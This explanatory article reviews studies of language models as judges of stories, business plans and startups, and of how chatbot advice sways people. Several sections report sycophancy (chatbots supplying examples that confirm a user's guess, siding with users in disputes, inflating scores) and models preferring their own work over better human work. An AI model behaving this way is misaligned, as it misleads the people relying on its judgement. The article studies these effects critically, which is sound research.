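Some newer models are just as lenient. In *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts*, Liu, Bahja and Lee (2026) turned the 14 Torrance-based questions into scores out of 10, where 10 meant ready for publication, and put them to three recent open models. One of these, Qwen3-Next-80B, gave a 10 in 93% of cases. The researchers dropped it and kept the other two, which used more of the scale, but their agreement with each other was only 0.206, where 1 would be perfect.

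### A strict judge, and a question turned round

A judge model can also be too strict. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet score 300 plot summaries, half written by people and half by models. The human plots averaged 2.69 out of 5 and the AI plots 2.02, the opposite of self-preference. Only three of the 300 scored at least 4 for both logic and originality, the researchers' threshold for counting a plot as creative. All three were by people, but the judge's accuracy was 51%, which they describe as close to random guessing.

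It seems to have ranked the plots better than that, judging by the average scores. If the scores follow bell curves with the reported spreads, a randomly chosen human plot would outscore a randomly chosen AI plot about 76% of the time. The main problem was the pass mark. The labels were also rough, because the researchers counted every human plot as creative and every AI plot as uncreative. When they asked annotators to compare sample pairs from this and two other collections, the annotators agreed with the labels 73% of the time.

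In another part of the study, a judge model read solutions to practical problems, such as new uses for household objects. The researchers asked whether each solution was conventional, and then whether it was unconventional. A yes to one question should mean a no to the other, but about 20% of the verdicts contradicted each other. Ordinary variation may explain some of this, since repeated judgements of the same item agreed across three runs only 40% of the time. A writer could try the same check by asking a chatbot, in separate conversations, whether a story is original and whether it is clichéd. If it says yes to both, neither answer is very reliable.

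### What people count as creative

*Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines why models and people disagree. Six models rated the importance of 26 standards that earlier research had found people use to judge whether an idea is creative. On average, the models treated 17 as important, with novelty at the top. They gave little weight to an idea's brand, fashionability or mass-market appeal.

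The researchers then collected 1,103 ideas from 293 people for two workplace problems and a water conservation task. Three trained raters and the six models scored every idea. The models' average score correlated at 0.50 with the raters' average. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, this means the models put two randomly chosen ideas in the same order as the raters about 67% of the time. Correlations for individual models ranged from 0.41 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 0.52 for GPT-4.1 mini, so combining all six was no better than using the best one. The models that recognised more of the 26 standards tended to match the raters better, but six models are too few to establish that this was the reason.

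In a third study, 1,195 people and the same models rated 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Adding a sentence about a product's reputation or market to its description raised people's creativity ratings by 0.18 points on average and the models' by 0.01. People's ratings rose most when they read that a product was fashionable (0.33) or had a prestigious brand (0.29).

The models may not have been wrong here, because a famous brand doesn't make an invention more inventive. Lyu and colleagues suggest that this insensitivity to brand could be useful for judging an idea on its merits. It is a drawback when predicting how the public will receive the idea.

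### The label on the page

Whether a person or a machine wrote a text considerably affects how models judge it. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, tested this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that tells the same trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They chose 30 of the exercises in Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 retell the story in the same 30 styles.

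Then 556 people and 13 models compared the two versions and chose the one that better matched the intended style. Some saw no authorship labels, some saw correct labels and some saw swapped labels. Each person judged five styles under only one of these conditions. In a second experiment, 14 models judged versions written by all 14. The table shows how often each group chose the AI version.

| Labels | People | 13 models | Second experiment, 14 models |
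|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% | 54.5% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% | 39.9% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% | 65.7% |
| Difference between swapped and correct | 13.7 points | 34.3 points | 25.8 points |

The texts were the same throughout, so the labels must have caused the differences. The labels affected each of the 13 models in the first experiment more than they affected people. The original labels named Queneau, whose reputation might have mattered. But the effect persisted when Haverals and Martin used plain labels such as "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and even when they credited the AI version to "an award-winning AI".

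One exercise banned the letter "e", a rule that anyone could check. Wright's translation obeys it, while GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version in 29% of runs when it was labelled correctly and in 64% when it was labelled as human. GPT-4o Mini praised the text for leaving out the letter. Among people, the share choosing GPT-4's version fell from 39% to 18% with the same change of label. Each percentage comes from fewer than 40 judgements, so the exact values are uncertain.

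The models' reasons also changed with the labels. In the Cockney exercise, Wright spells words to show the accent, while GPT-4 mostly uses slang. With correct labels, models praised Wright's spelling as authentic and chose GPT-4's version in 23% of runs. With the labels swapped, they chose GPT-4's version in 90% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 called Wright's version "nearly incomprehensible". A writer who read only one of these explanations would probably find it convincing.

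This preference for human authors seems to contradict the self-preference that Tutone and colleagues reported, but their judge model was given no labels. Without a label, a judge model can judge only the text, and may favour the smooth, regular prose that models tend to write. A label adds a second influence. Haverals and Martin suggest that models learn to associate the words "AI-generated" with criticism because the two often appear together in their training text. Both influences could be operating in the science fiction exercise, where the models chose GPT-4's version 79% of the time without labels, 46% when it was correctly labelled as AI-written and 85% when it was wrongly labelled as human-written.

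Blind self-preference is the less consistent of the two effects. Across all 30 styles, models shown unlabelled texts chose GPT-4's version less often than people did, and the judge used by Lu and colleagues preferred human plots. The studies differ in ways that could explain this. Tutone and colleagues used stories by Reddit users and asked about general quality, while Haverals and Martin used a celebrated author and asked only about style. Expert writers sometimes prefer AI text in blind readings too. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes interviews with 21 writers who had compared passages this way. Many lost confidence in their taste after learning they had chosen the AI's work.

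Writers can get kinder feedback when they say "I wrote this", and they could get harsher feedback on the same words if they admit that a chatbot helped with the draft.

### Finding faults in a draft

A list of faults may be more useful than a verdict, because the writer can check each fault against the text. In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) tested how well models find faults by damaging 326 very short stories. They deleted a sentence, swapped two neighbouring sentences, or translated the story into German and back ten times. Eight models commented on the damaged and original stories, and three people assessed each of 1,920 comments.

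GPT-4 did best overall. On a scale from 0 to 1, its comments scored 0.94 for being specific to the story, 0.83 for improving it if followed, 0.76 for fixing what the assessor considered the biggest problem, and 0.59 for fixing the flaws the researchers had introduced. Models noticed the awkward wording left by repeated translation more easily than a missing or misplaced sentence. A writer might therefore get sensible advice about phrasing from a model that has overlooked a gap in the plot.

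The models were poor at recognising when a story needed no work. The researchers told them to call a story perfect if they saw no problems. When GPT-4 called a story perfect, it was an undamaged original only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for a story picked at random. The models also gave worse advice about the originals than about the damaged stories.

The prompt also affected the quality of the criticism. Comments scored 0.72 for fixing the biggest problem when the models listed faults by type, but 0.44 when the researchers asked them to find the one problem in the text. A list has more chances to include the main fault, so the higher score doesn't prove that the models understood the stories better.

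These models are now old, and most drafts are longer than a few sentences. Liu and colleagues provide newer evidence from stories of 4,000 to 8,000 words. They had another model check 700 comments from each of their two remaining judges. It found that 91% of one judge's comments and 83% of the other's were faithful to the story, while the rest described something that wasn't in it. At least 95% of each judge's comments were specific to the story. The two judges' criticism was therefore much more dependable than their scores, on which they barely agreed. But when a further model merged their comments into a single review, the share that was faithful fell to 73%. No person checked the comments, and a comment can be faithful to a story without identifying its most serious fault.

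### Experts, readers and sales

Even a model that matched expert opinion perfectly couldn't predict whether ordinary readers will like a book. The experts in the *New Yorker* study judged qualities such as subtext and originality of form, which someone looking for a fast thriller may not care about. *LitBench* comes closer to popular taste, but people who vote on free stories on Reddit don't necessarily buy novels.

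Sales also depend on things outside the manuscript, such as the author's name, the cover, the price and the publisher's marketing. Lyu and colleagues found that one sentence about brand or fashion could change people's opinion of the same product, and a book's reputation may have a similar effect. None of these studies followed a manuscript to an agent, a publisher or a bookshop, so they provide no direct evidence that a story admired by experts, or by a model that agrees with them, will sell.

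## Comparisons with business experts and with later results

Investors keep records of the companies they considered, so researchers can compare a model's verdict on a business plan with what experts thought of the company and with what later happened to it. The studies of creative writing lacked the comparison with later results.

### Ranking business models

Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, had language models and human experts judge two sets of 60 business models, which are descriptions of how a company would make money. AI wrote one set, and entrants to a startup competition at an American university wrote the other. The judges saw two business models from the same industry at a time and chose the one they thought more likely to succeed. The researchers then ranked the business models by the share of comparisons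 each won. They used language models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, told them to answer in roles such as founder, investor or industry expert, and varied the prompt.

Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making* reports that a single verdict often depended on which business model came first. On the AI-written set, GPT-4 Turbo made the same choice in both orders 80.9% of the time, but Claude 2 did so only 42.2% of the time. On the competition entries, the rate ranged from 78.1% for Llama 3 to 29.9% for GPT-3.5. Choosing at random would give 50%, and a judge can do worse than that only by favouring a position. If the content made no difference and the judge picked one position with probability $q$, its two choices would match with probability $2q(1-q)$, which equals 29.9% when $q$ is about 82%.

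The combined verdicts were much better. The table compares the ranking from all models, roles and prompts with the experts' ranking.

| Agreement with experts | AI-written set | Competition entries |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of win shares | About 0.67 | About 0.67 |
| Rank correlation | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Industries with the same top choice | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

If the scores follow bell curves, these rank correlations mean that the combined models ranked two business models in the same order as the experts about 66% of the time for the AI-written set and 76% for the competition entries. The sixty business models covered ten industries, an average of six each, so guessing would match the experts' top choice in one or two industries. Human non-experts matched it in two on the AI-written set. The combined models clearly did better than that, but in at least half of the industries their top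 choice differed from the experts'.

Adding more verdicts raised agreement more than varying the models, roles and prompts did. This is a little surprising, since repeated verdicts from one model share many of their errors. It is possibly because these models had such large order effects, which averaging over both orders cancels. The models are now old, and the newer ones in the research-proposal experiment mostly changed their verdicts less often when the order was reversed.

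The earlier study *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* used material from a startup accelerator and a competition, and concluded that language models could evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) reports that the correlation between GPT-3.5's scores and the expert judges' scores in that study was 0.52. Whether 0.52 is good depends on how closely the judges agreed with one another.

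### How far business experts agree

Business experts hardly agree on some questions. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, collected about 3,100 expert scores for some 300 product ideas that AI systems had developed from patents. The experts had at least five years' experience in their field and used a common scoring guide. The table shows their agreement in two of the three fields, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is negative when experts agree less than they would by chance.

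| Quality | Language technology | Materials chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Technical validity | −0.03 | −0.28 |
| Innovativeness | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Competitive advantage | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Need for the product | −0.23 | 0.05 |
| Market size | 0.48 | 0.08 |

Some of this disagreement comes from differences in strictness. If one expert's scores were spread evenly over 1, 2 and 3, and another expert ranked the ideas identically but always scored them one point higher, alpha would be only about 0.45, although the two would always choose the same idea. The experts' average scores did differ a good deal, especially for need and market size. Experts also skipped the later questions when an idea was too vague, which may have lowered agreement by narrowing the range of ideas scored on those questions.

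Hirota and colleagues report that the experts agreed better on which ideas were in the stronger half. For each pair of experts, they divided the number of ideas that both had placed above their own median by the number that at least one had. Two experts who each picked half of the ideas at random would score about 0.33, because both would pick a quarter of the ideas and at least one would pick three quarters. The published scores include 0.71, which is well above chance, and 0.33, which is no better than chance.

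The researchers then asked judge models of several sizes to predict each expert's scores. When the models had only the scoring guide, agreement was near zero on many of the six qualities. It improved when they also saw examples of other experts' scores, and improved further when the examples came from the same expert. So an expert's standards are fairly stable but personal, and a scoring guide doesn't convey them. The founder who asks whether her meal-kit plan is any good gives the model even less information about the standards to apply than a scoring guide would.

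### Higher scores than experts give

Averaging experts' scores partly cancels out their disagreements, but a judge model can be lenient compared with that average. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in the payments industry in *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*. Five models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, explained which kinds of merchant are risky for payment companies and why. Grocery shops, for example, are low-risk, and betting sites are high-risk. The same models then scored all the explanations out of 10, as did 26 people from the industry using the same criteria. On average, the models' scores were 0.46 points higher than the industry experts' scores.

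A difference of half a point can matter a good deal near a pass mark. If experts' scores for business plans average 6.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and an investor reads only plans scoring at least 7, the experts would pass 31% of plans. A judge that scored every plan 0.46 points higher would pass 48%. The real gap for business plans could be larger or smaller, because the texts scored here were short explanations written by AI, not plans written by founders who wanted a good score.

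Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 scored their own explanations 0.77 and 0.71 points higher than the other models did, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored theirs 0.33 and 0.31 points lower. The latter two were also the closest to the human experts, so they may have been strict with all work, not just their own, while the other models were lenient. Hiding the name of the model that wrote each explanation reduced these gaps by about a quarter on average but didn't reverse any of them.

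Wang and colleagues also report how much each model's scores varied over ten runs. However, they instructed the model to make ten scoring passes and report the mean and spread itself, so the reported spreads may be poor estimates of how much scores would vary across ten separate conversations.

Self-preference also appears in the strongest current models. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models preferred their own output to human work that was better. Epoch graded the results by the standard it expects of employees, and none of the six models met it. In October, Hong and colleagues had reported an average score of 65% for the leading models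 at the time, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

This could mislead the founder if she asks a chatbot to rewrite her plan and then asks it which version is stronger. But Epoch's tasks weren't business plans, and a model that overrates its own work may still compare two drafts by other people fairly.

### Advice that hardly depends on the company

A model's verdict can also be consistent because the details of the case barely affect it. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, asked seven models to choose between opposing strategies, 50 times each. There were seven such choices:

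- exploring new markets or exploiting existing ones
- centralising or decentralising authority
- short-term or long-term performance
- competing or collaborating
- radical or incremental innovation
- offering something distinctive or competing on cost
- using technology to replace workers or to assist them

Nearly all the models favored the same option on most of these choices. They overwhelmingly recommended offering something distinctive, assisting workers and putting the long term first, and split only on whether to explore or exploit. The researchers call this fashionable advice "trendslop" and suggest that it reflects how often online business writing praises such strategies.

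They then ran more than 15,000 trials with different prompts on ChatGPT. For distinctiveness and assisting workers, no change of prompt lowered the share of fashionable answers by even 2%. For the other five choices, new prompts shifted the answers by 22% on average, sometimes towards the fashionable option and sometimes away from it. Much of that shift came from the order of the two options, as reversing them made the usual answer 19% less likely. In another 15,000 trials, the researchers described the organisation, for example as a bank, a technology startup or a traditional construction company. This context shifted the answers by only 11% on average.

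Suppose the founder asks whether to sell the cheapest meal kits in the city or the most distinctive ones, and the chatbot recommends distinctive ones in all 50 conversations. If it would give the same advice to a company whose only advantage is cheap delivery, she has learned nothing about her own company, and asking again would only make the advice seem more reliable.

The experiments don't show that the advice is wrong. Romasanta and colleagues treat an even split as neutral, but if few companies can win on cost, a good adviser who knows nothing about a company might also recommend distinctiveness every time. Knowing that the company is a bank isn't enough to tell which strategy is better either. A stronger test would use companies for which the unfashionable strategy was clearly better and count how often the models recommended it.

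When ChatGPT didn't have to choose one strategy, it often recommended both at once. The researchers regard this as poor advice, because being cheapest and being distinctive require different kinds of company. Such advice would also be impossible to test, since the founder could attribute either success or failure to it.

### When the model already knows the result

Experts can be wrong about the market, so a better test of validity is whether a model's verdicts predict what happens. Researchers usually test this by giving the model old business plans and comparing its scores with the known results. This method risks look-ahead bias, which occurs when the model has information from after the decision.

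Suppose a researcher gives a current model the 2021 plan of a meal-kit company that closed in 2023. The model may have learned about the closure from news stories in its training text. If it can search the web, it may find news of the closure or find no trace of the company. If it calls the plan weak for either reason, the test still counts this as a correct forecast. No such news exists about the founder's plan, so the model's test score would overstate its usefulness to her. Removing the company's name from the plan reduces the problem but doesn't reliably eliminate it.

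A judge can also look perceptive simply by favouring recent plans, because young companies haven't had time to fail. In *DealsFlow*, Tang and Carson (2026) studied 243 investments by a British fund, Sapphire Capital Partners. None of the 73 made in the last two years had become a write-off, an investment that has lost all its value. As a result, ranking the investments by year alone, newest first, placed a surviving company above a write-off 72% of the time.

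### Startup scores and what happened next

Tang and Carson therefore focused on the 142 investments that were at least three years old, of which 43 were write-offs and 22 had more than doubled. Their system gave GPT-6 Luna each company's original pitch, its entry in the official company register and web search results. The model scored the company from 0 to 100 in six categories, such as founders, market and finances, and ordinary code combined the scores. The full system also capped scores that lacked outside evidence and added a second, sceptical pass. The table compares the resulting rankings with simpler ones.

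| Basis of the ranking | Rank correlation with value | Survivor ranked above write-off |
|---|---|---|
| Full DealsFlow system | 0.45 | 71% |
| One scoring pass by the model | 0.38 | 68% |
| Sector, stage and size of first investment | 0.27 | 64% |
| Amount of outside evidence | 0.22 | 61% |
| Size of first investment alone | 0.03 | 51% |
| Guessing | 0 | 50% |

The single pass is closest to what a chatbot user gets. If its scores follow bell curves, about 19% of the companies in the higher-scoring half would be write-offs, compared with 41% in the lower-scoring half. That difference is useful to a fund deciding which of a hundred applications to read first, but much less useful to a founder with one plan, because most companies in the lower half would survive.

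The scores were also generous in absolute terms. In the single pass, write-offs averaged 67.5, within the 55 to 74 range that the scoring guide defined as credible with open questions. But analysts and a committee had approved all of these companies, so most of the pitches probably did look credible at the time.

Look-ahead bias may explain some of even this modest accuracy. The web searches had no date limit, the register showed each company's current status, and GPT-6 Luna's training text ran to May 2026, after most of the results. The system found outside evidence for 64% of the factual categories for companies that had more than doubled in value, and for 38% for write-offs. Promising companies may have left more evidence from the start, or success may have produced the evidence later. Tang and Carson say they can't tell which. They also scored each company only once per version of the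 system, so they don't know how much a score would change on a second run.

The system was better at finding facts than at forecasting. Reviewers checked its reports on 20 new applications and found that the sources fully supported 84% of the 240 cited claims, although 14 of the reports needed a correction. The reviewers worked with the fund, which co-owns the system.

Bae, Malberg and colleagues (2026) controlled look-ahead bias more strictly in *DIALECTIC*. They took 259 startups that five venture capital funds had considered in 2021, and used date filters and old copies of the data to limit what the system could see. These restrictions excluded more than 90% of the companies they started with. GPT-5 mini gathered facts about each startup, wrote arguments for and against investing, criticised and revised them, and scored the ones it kept. The startup's final score depended on which side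 had the stronger arguments. A startup counted as successful if it had raised a further large round of funding (series A or later) by September 2025. By this measure, 25% of the startups succeeded.

The researchers chose DIALECTIC's settings using half of the startups and tested it on the other half. They measured its ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of chosen startups that succeed, and recall is the share of all successful startups that are chosen. The area summarises precision as an investor chooses more startups from the top of the ranking. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the same as the overall success rate of 0.25. DIALECTIC scored 0.242 on the test half, so there is no sign that it ranked those startups better than chance.

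It did better on the half used to choose the settings, but that is a weaker test because the researchers chose the settings that worked best there. The test half had only about 32 successes, so the researchers could have missed a modest ability to predict.

The two studies don't establish that DealsFlow's apparent skill came from look-ahead bias and vanished when Bae and colleagues removed it. DIALECTIC used an older and smaller model, and raising another round is a different kind of success from a rise in value. DIALECTIC's date filters also couldn't remove anything GPT-5 mini had learned in training, and the model saw the companies' names.

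### How well investors predict success

Bae and colleagues conclude that their system matches the precision of human investors, but this is a low standard in their data. The funds invested in 6 of the 259 startups, and 2 of the 6 succeeded, a success rate of 33% compared with 25% for the whole group. Someone who picked six startups at random would find at least two successes 47% of the time, so we can't tell from these investments whether the investors had any skill.

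We also can't learn much from the comparison about the companies investors passed over. A fund has limited money and may lose a company to a rival, so not investing doesn't necessarily mean it expected the company to fail. Investing can also affect the result, since the fund's money and contacts make the next round easier to raise.

Of the British fund's 49 investments that were at least five years old, 15 were write-offs and 15 had more than doubled in value. Nearly a third had lost everything, even though specialists had read each plan and questioned some of them before investing. The size of the fund's first investment is a rough measure of its confidence, since it also depends on how much the company needs. Ranking companies by this amount put a survivor above a write-off 51% of the time, about what chance would give. The fund's first decision, whether to invest at all, may have been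 much better than chance, but nobody recorded what became of the applications it rejected.

Investors can do well even with many wrong verdicts. The fund's investments were together worth 1.53 times what it had put in, and ten companies accounted for about half of the total value. It could afford the write-offs because it had also invested in those ten. The founder has only one company, so a judge accurate enough for an investor may not be accurate enough for her.

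### Running a simulated company

A simulation gives results quickly, and researchers can disguise it so that a model won't recognise it. Allen and McDonald used Back Bay Battery, a business school exercise in which the player runs a battery manufacturer for eight years. An established type of battery brings in about 80% of revenue at first but later declines. A new type starts at about 20% and can grow quickly, but only after several years of investment. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a limited research budget.

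Allen and McDonald tested 34 models on the business exercise Back Bay Battery and compared their results with the first attempts of 249 MBA students. To prevent look-ahead bias, they rewrote the briefing and changed the names of the company, its products and its markets. This seems to have worked. Four of six models described the exercise and its solution in detail when asked how to win Back Bay Battery, but none gave relevant advice when asked about it under the new name.

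The researchers combined total profit, total revenue and final revenue from the new battery into one score, weighting each equally. Models from 2022 and 2023 did worse than the average student, while several from late 2024 and early 2025, such as o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, did better. Later and generally more capable models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, again scored below the student average. GPT-5 made high profits from the old battery but invested little in the new one.

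The ranking depends partly on the scoring. The researchers didn't at first tell the models which goal mattered most, and a judge who cared only about profit would have rated GPT-5 highly. But when the researchers told the models to concentrate on the new technology, GPT-5 improved only slightly and still scored below the best results from the original instructions. The students also had an advantage, because their course covered this kind of dilemma. The models are at least a year old, so the results don't show how current ones would do.

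GPT-5's decisions in the simulation seem inconsistent with the fashionable advice that models gave in the trendslop experiments. In those experiments, the models nearly always chose the long term over the short term, and ChatGPT also favoured exploring new markets over exploiting existing ones. In the simulation, GPT-5 recommended stopping research on the new battery because of "long lead times and poor fit with current market requirements". The tasks differ, since the experiments required a choice between two phrases and the simulation required a series of budgets. Still, a chatbot may advise a founder to invest for the long term and then draw up a budget for next year that contradicts that advice.

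## Experiments on people who act on AI advice

A mistaken verdict does harm only if somebody acts on it. People may ignore a chatbot, allow for its flattery, or follow its advice and make a worse decision than they would have made alone. In Naveed and Fain's study, for instance, people writing emails did about equally well with flattering and frank feedback. Results from experiments on other decisions seem to conflict on whether AI advice helps, partly because researchers have compared it with very different alternatives.

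### Managers forecasting a share price

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked about 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia, as they report in *Research*, an article for Harvard Business Review. According to Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, each participant saw a recent chart of the price and privately forecast its level in a month. The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to discuss the share in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to their peers. Everyone then made a second forecast.

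Managers who consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20. When the month was over, the ChatGPT group's second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, and the discussion group's proved more accurate. The ChatGPT group also became more likely to use decimals in their forecasts, which the researchers treat as a sign of overconfidence. But a manager might have copied a decimal from ChatGPT's reply, so asking people how sure they were would have been a better measure.

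Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the kind of consultation probably caused their forecasts to move in different directions. The finding about accuracy is much weaker, since all 300 people were forecasting the same price and it had only one outcome. Both groups began with a similar average forecast, $F$. The ChatGPT group's average then rose to about $F + 5.11$, and the discussion group's fell to about $F - 2.20$. The discussion group's average was closer to the truth if the price ended below the halfway point, $F + 1.46$, so a good enough month for Nvidia would have made the ChatGPT group look more accurate. Using more shares and more months would solve this problem, but recruiting more managers would not.

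The experiment also had no group that reconsidered alone, so some of the change in each group may have come from second thoughts. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT had its effect because, among other reasons, it extrapolated from the past rise in the price, its detailed answers impressed people, and it didn't hold back for fear of looking naive, as a colleague might. Two groups are too few to separate these explanations. The version of ChatGPT used in the experiment also had no current market data, which many chatbots can now look up.

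### Examples that fit a guess

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) uses a task with a known answer, adapted from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. The solver sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to find the rule behind them. In Wason's version, the solver proposes other sequences and learns whether each one obeys the rule. Many people guess something like "even numbers that go up by two" and test it with sequences that fit, such as 8-10-12. Wason's rule is "increasing numbers", so these sequences always pass, and people grow confident in a rule that is too narrow. A sequence that breaks their guess, such as 1-2-3, would also pass, which would show them their mistake.

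In the new version, the rule was "all three numbers are even", and a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 supplied the sequences. The 557 participants first saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be right, from 0 to 100. The chatbot then showed them a new sequence, and they guessed and rated again. After a third round, the researchers checked the final guess. They had randomly assigned each person to one of five chatbots, which differed in how they chose the sequences. The table shows the results for four of them.

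| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To break the guess (for example 2-8-14) | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the guess (for example 8-10-12) | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The fifth chatbot had instructions to validate the user enthusiastically, and 11.8% of the people who used it found the rule. The chatbot with no special instructions had about the same effect as the one instructed to give examples that fit the user's guess. People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as people who used the ordinary chatbot.

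Bayes' rule explains why examples that fit a guess are so persuasive. Suppose the puzzle uses only even numbers up to 20, which allows 1,000 sequences of three, and a participant guesses that the rule is "up by two", which only 8 of them obey. If the participant thinks the chatbot picks at random from all the sequences that obey the rule, then 8-10-12 has a 1 in 8 chance of appearing under "up by two" and a 1 in 1,000 chance under "any even numbers", so seeing it should multiply the odds on the guess by 125. But if the chatbot picks only from sequences that fit the guess, 8-10-12 has a 1 in 8 chance of appearing under either rule, and the odds should not change. A sequence picked at random from all 1,000 would disprove the guess 992 times out of 1,000. The participant reasons correctly but is wrong about how the chatbot chose the example.

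Batista and Griffiths also prove a more general result about ideal reasoners who make this mistake. If a chatbot draws its examples from each person's current guess, the share of people holding each view stays the same on average, while each person grows more certain. If 90 of 100 people began with "up by two" and 10 with "even numbers", the split would be about the same afterwards. This can happen even when every example is true, as in the simulated spirals of Chandra and colleagues.

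The founder could run into this problem if she told a chatbot that busy parents would love her meal kits and asked for examples. It might describe three meal-kit companies that do well with families. All three could be real, but the chatbot would probably find three even if most meal-kit companies for families had failed.

People who saw sequences chosen to break their guess found the rule more often than those who saw sequences that fit it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). One possible reason is that 2-8-14 rules out "up by two" but suggests another rule that is too narrow, "even numbers that go up in equal steps". The evidence a chatbot selects to contradict a user's guess still depends on that guess.

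In the random group, 16.1% of people gave no final rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw fitting examples. This difference in dropout probably doesn't explain the result. If 16.1% of the random group had also given no final guess and all of them would have failed, the discovery rate would still have been about 25%. A more serious limitation is that the researchers chose a rule broader than most people's first guess. If the rule had been "even numbers that go up by two", fitting examples would have made people more confident in the right answer. Everyone used a chatbot, so we can't tell from the experiment whether an ordinary chatbot is worse than none.

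### Trust in advice that agrees

In an experiment by Myra Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in March 2026, about 2,400 people discussed disputes from their own lives with a chatbot (O'Brien, 2026, *AI is so sycophantic there's a Reddit channel called 'AITA' documenting its sociopathic advice*). Those whose chatbot was too ready to take their side ended up surer of their position and less inclined to apologise or make amends. They also trusted and preferred the agreeable chatbot. Batista and Griffiths add that people rated it as less biased, so a user's impression that an adviser is fair may partly reflect how much the adviser agrees with them.

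Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that this experiment compared a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic with one instructed not to be. The experiment shows that agreement can harden people's views, but it doesn't show whether they would have been better off without a chatbot.

### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment included people who received no advice. They recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each of them 10 of 30 decision tasks from earlier research. The tasks included estimating a tax bill, dividing money between a savings account and a fund, and deciding how much of $3 to give to a stranger.

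For each task, participants read the instructions and said which way they were leaning, such as towards giving the stranger little or a lot. They then decided without advice on about a third of the tasks. On the others, they first talked for about three minutes to a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The chatbot had either ordinary instructions or instructions to make participants feel confident in their leaning. The suggested opening message included the participant's leaning.

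The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. On average, 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning, and the figure was 77% for the more sycophantic version. If people had taken these arguments at face value, those who leaned up and those who leaned down should have moved further apart. The researchers tested this by calculating

$$\text{change in gap} = (\bar{x}_{\text{up}} - \bar{x}_{\text{down}})_{\text{chat}} - (\bar{x}_{\text{up}} - \bar{x}_{\text{down}})_{\text{no chat}}$$

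where $\bar{x}$ is the average choice of each group, measured in standard deviations.

Without a chat, the gap was 1.03. After a chat with the ordinary chatbot, people who had leaned up chose 0.11 lower and people who had leaned down chose 0.10 higher, so the gap shrank by about a fifth, to 0.81. After a chat with the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was 1.00, which was not significantly different from the gap without a chat. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap.

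With marginally significant results (p < 0.10) included, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap on 10 tasks and widened it on one, which asked how much people would pay for coffee. Chance alone should produce about three results at that threshold among 30 tasks, so the coffee result may be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain ten results in the same direction.

A narrower gap is not always an improvement. A generous person and a selfish one should give different amounts to a stranger, and a chatbot that moved both towards the middle might have led each away from what they wanted. The ordinary chatbot did make people more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations, on the seven tasks that the researchers classed as objective, such as the tax estimate. People felt more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, but Batista and Griffiths's participants also grew more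 confident while holding on to a wrong answer.

### Allowing for flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect a certain amount of flattery and subtract it. Suppose that an unbiased reading of the founder's plan would give it a score of $s$, that the chatbot adds $b$ points of flattery, and that she expects $e$ points. She will treat the plan as worth

$$(s + b) - e = s + (b - e)$$

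If she expects the right amount of flattery, $b$ and $e$ cancel out. Suppose the plan deserves a 6 and the chatbot adds 2 points, as she expects. It gives the plan an 8, and she reads that as a 6. If she then improves the plan by a point, the chatbot gives it a 9, and she correctly reads that as a 7. But if the plan stays the same and a new version of the chatbot adds 3 points, she also sees a 9 and reads it as a 7, which is a point too high. Even if she allows for the usual flattery, extra flattery can mislead her because she can't tell it from a real improvement.

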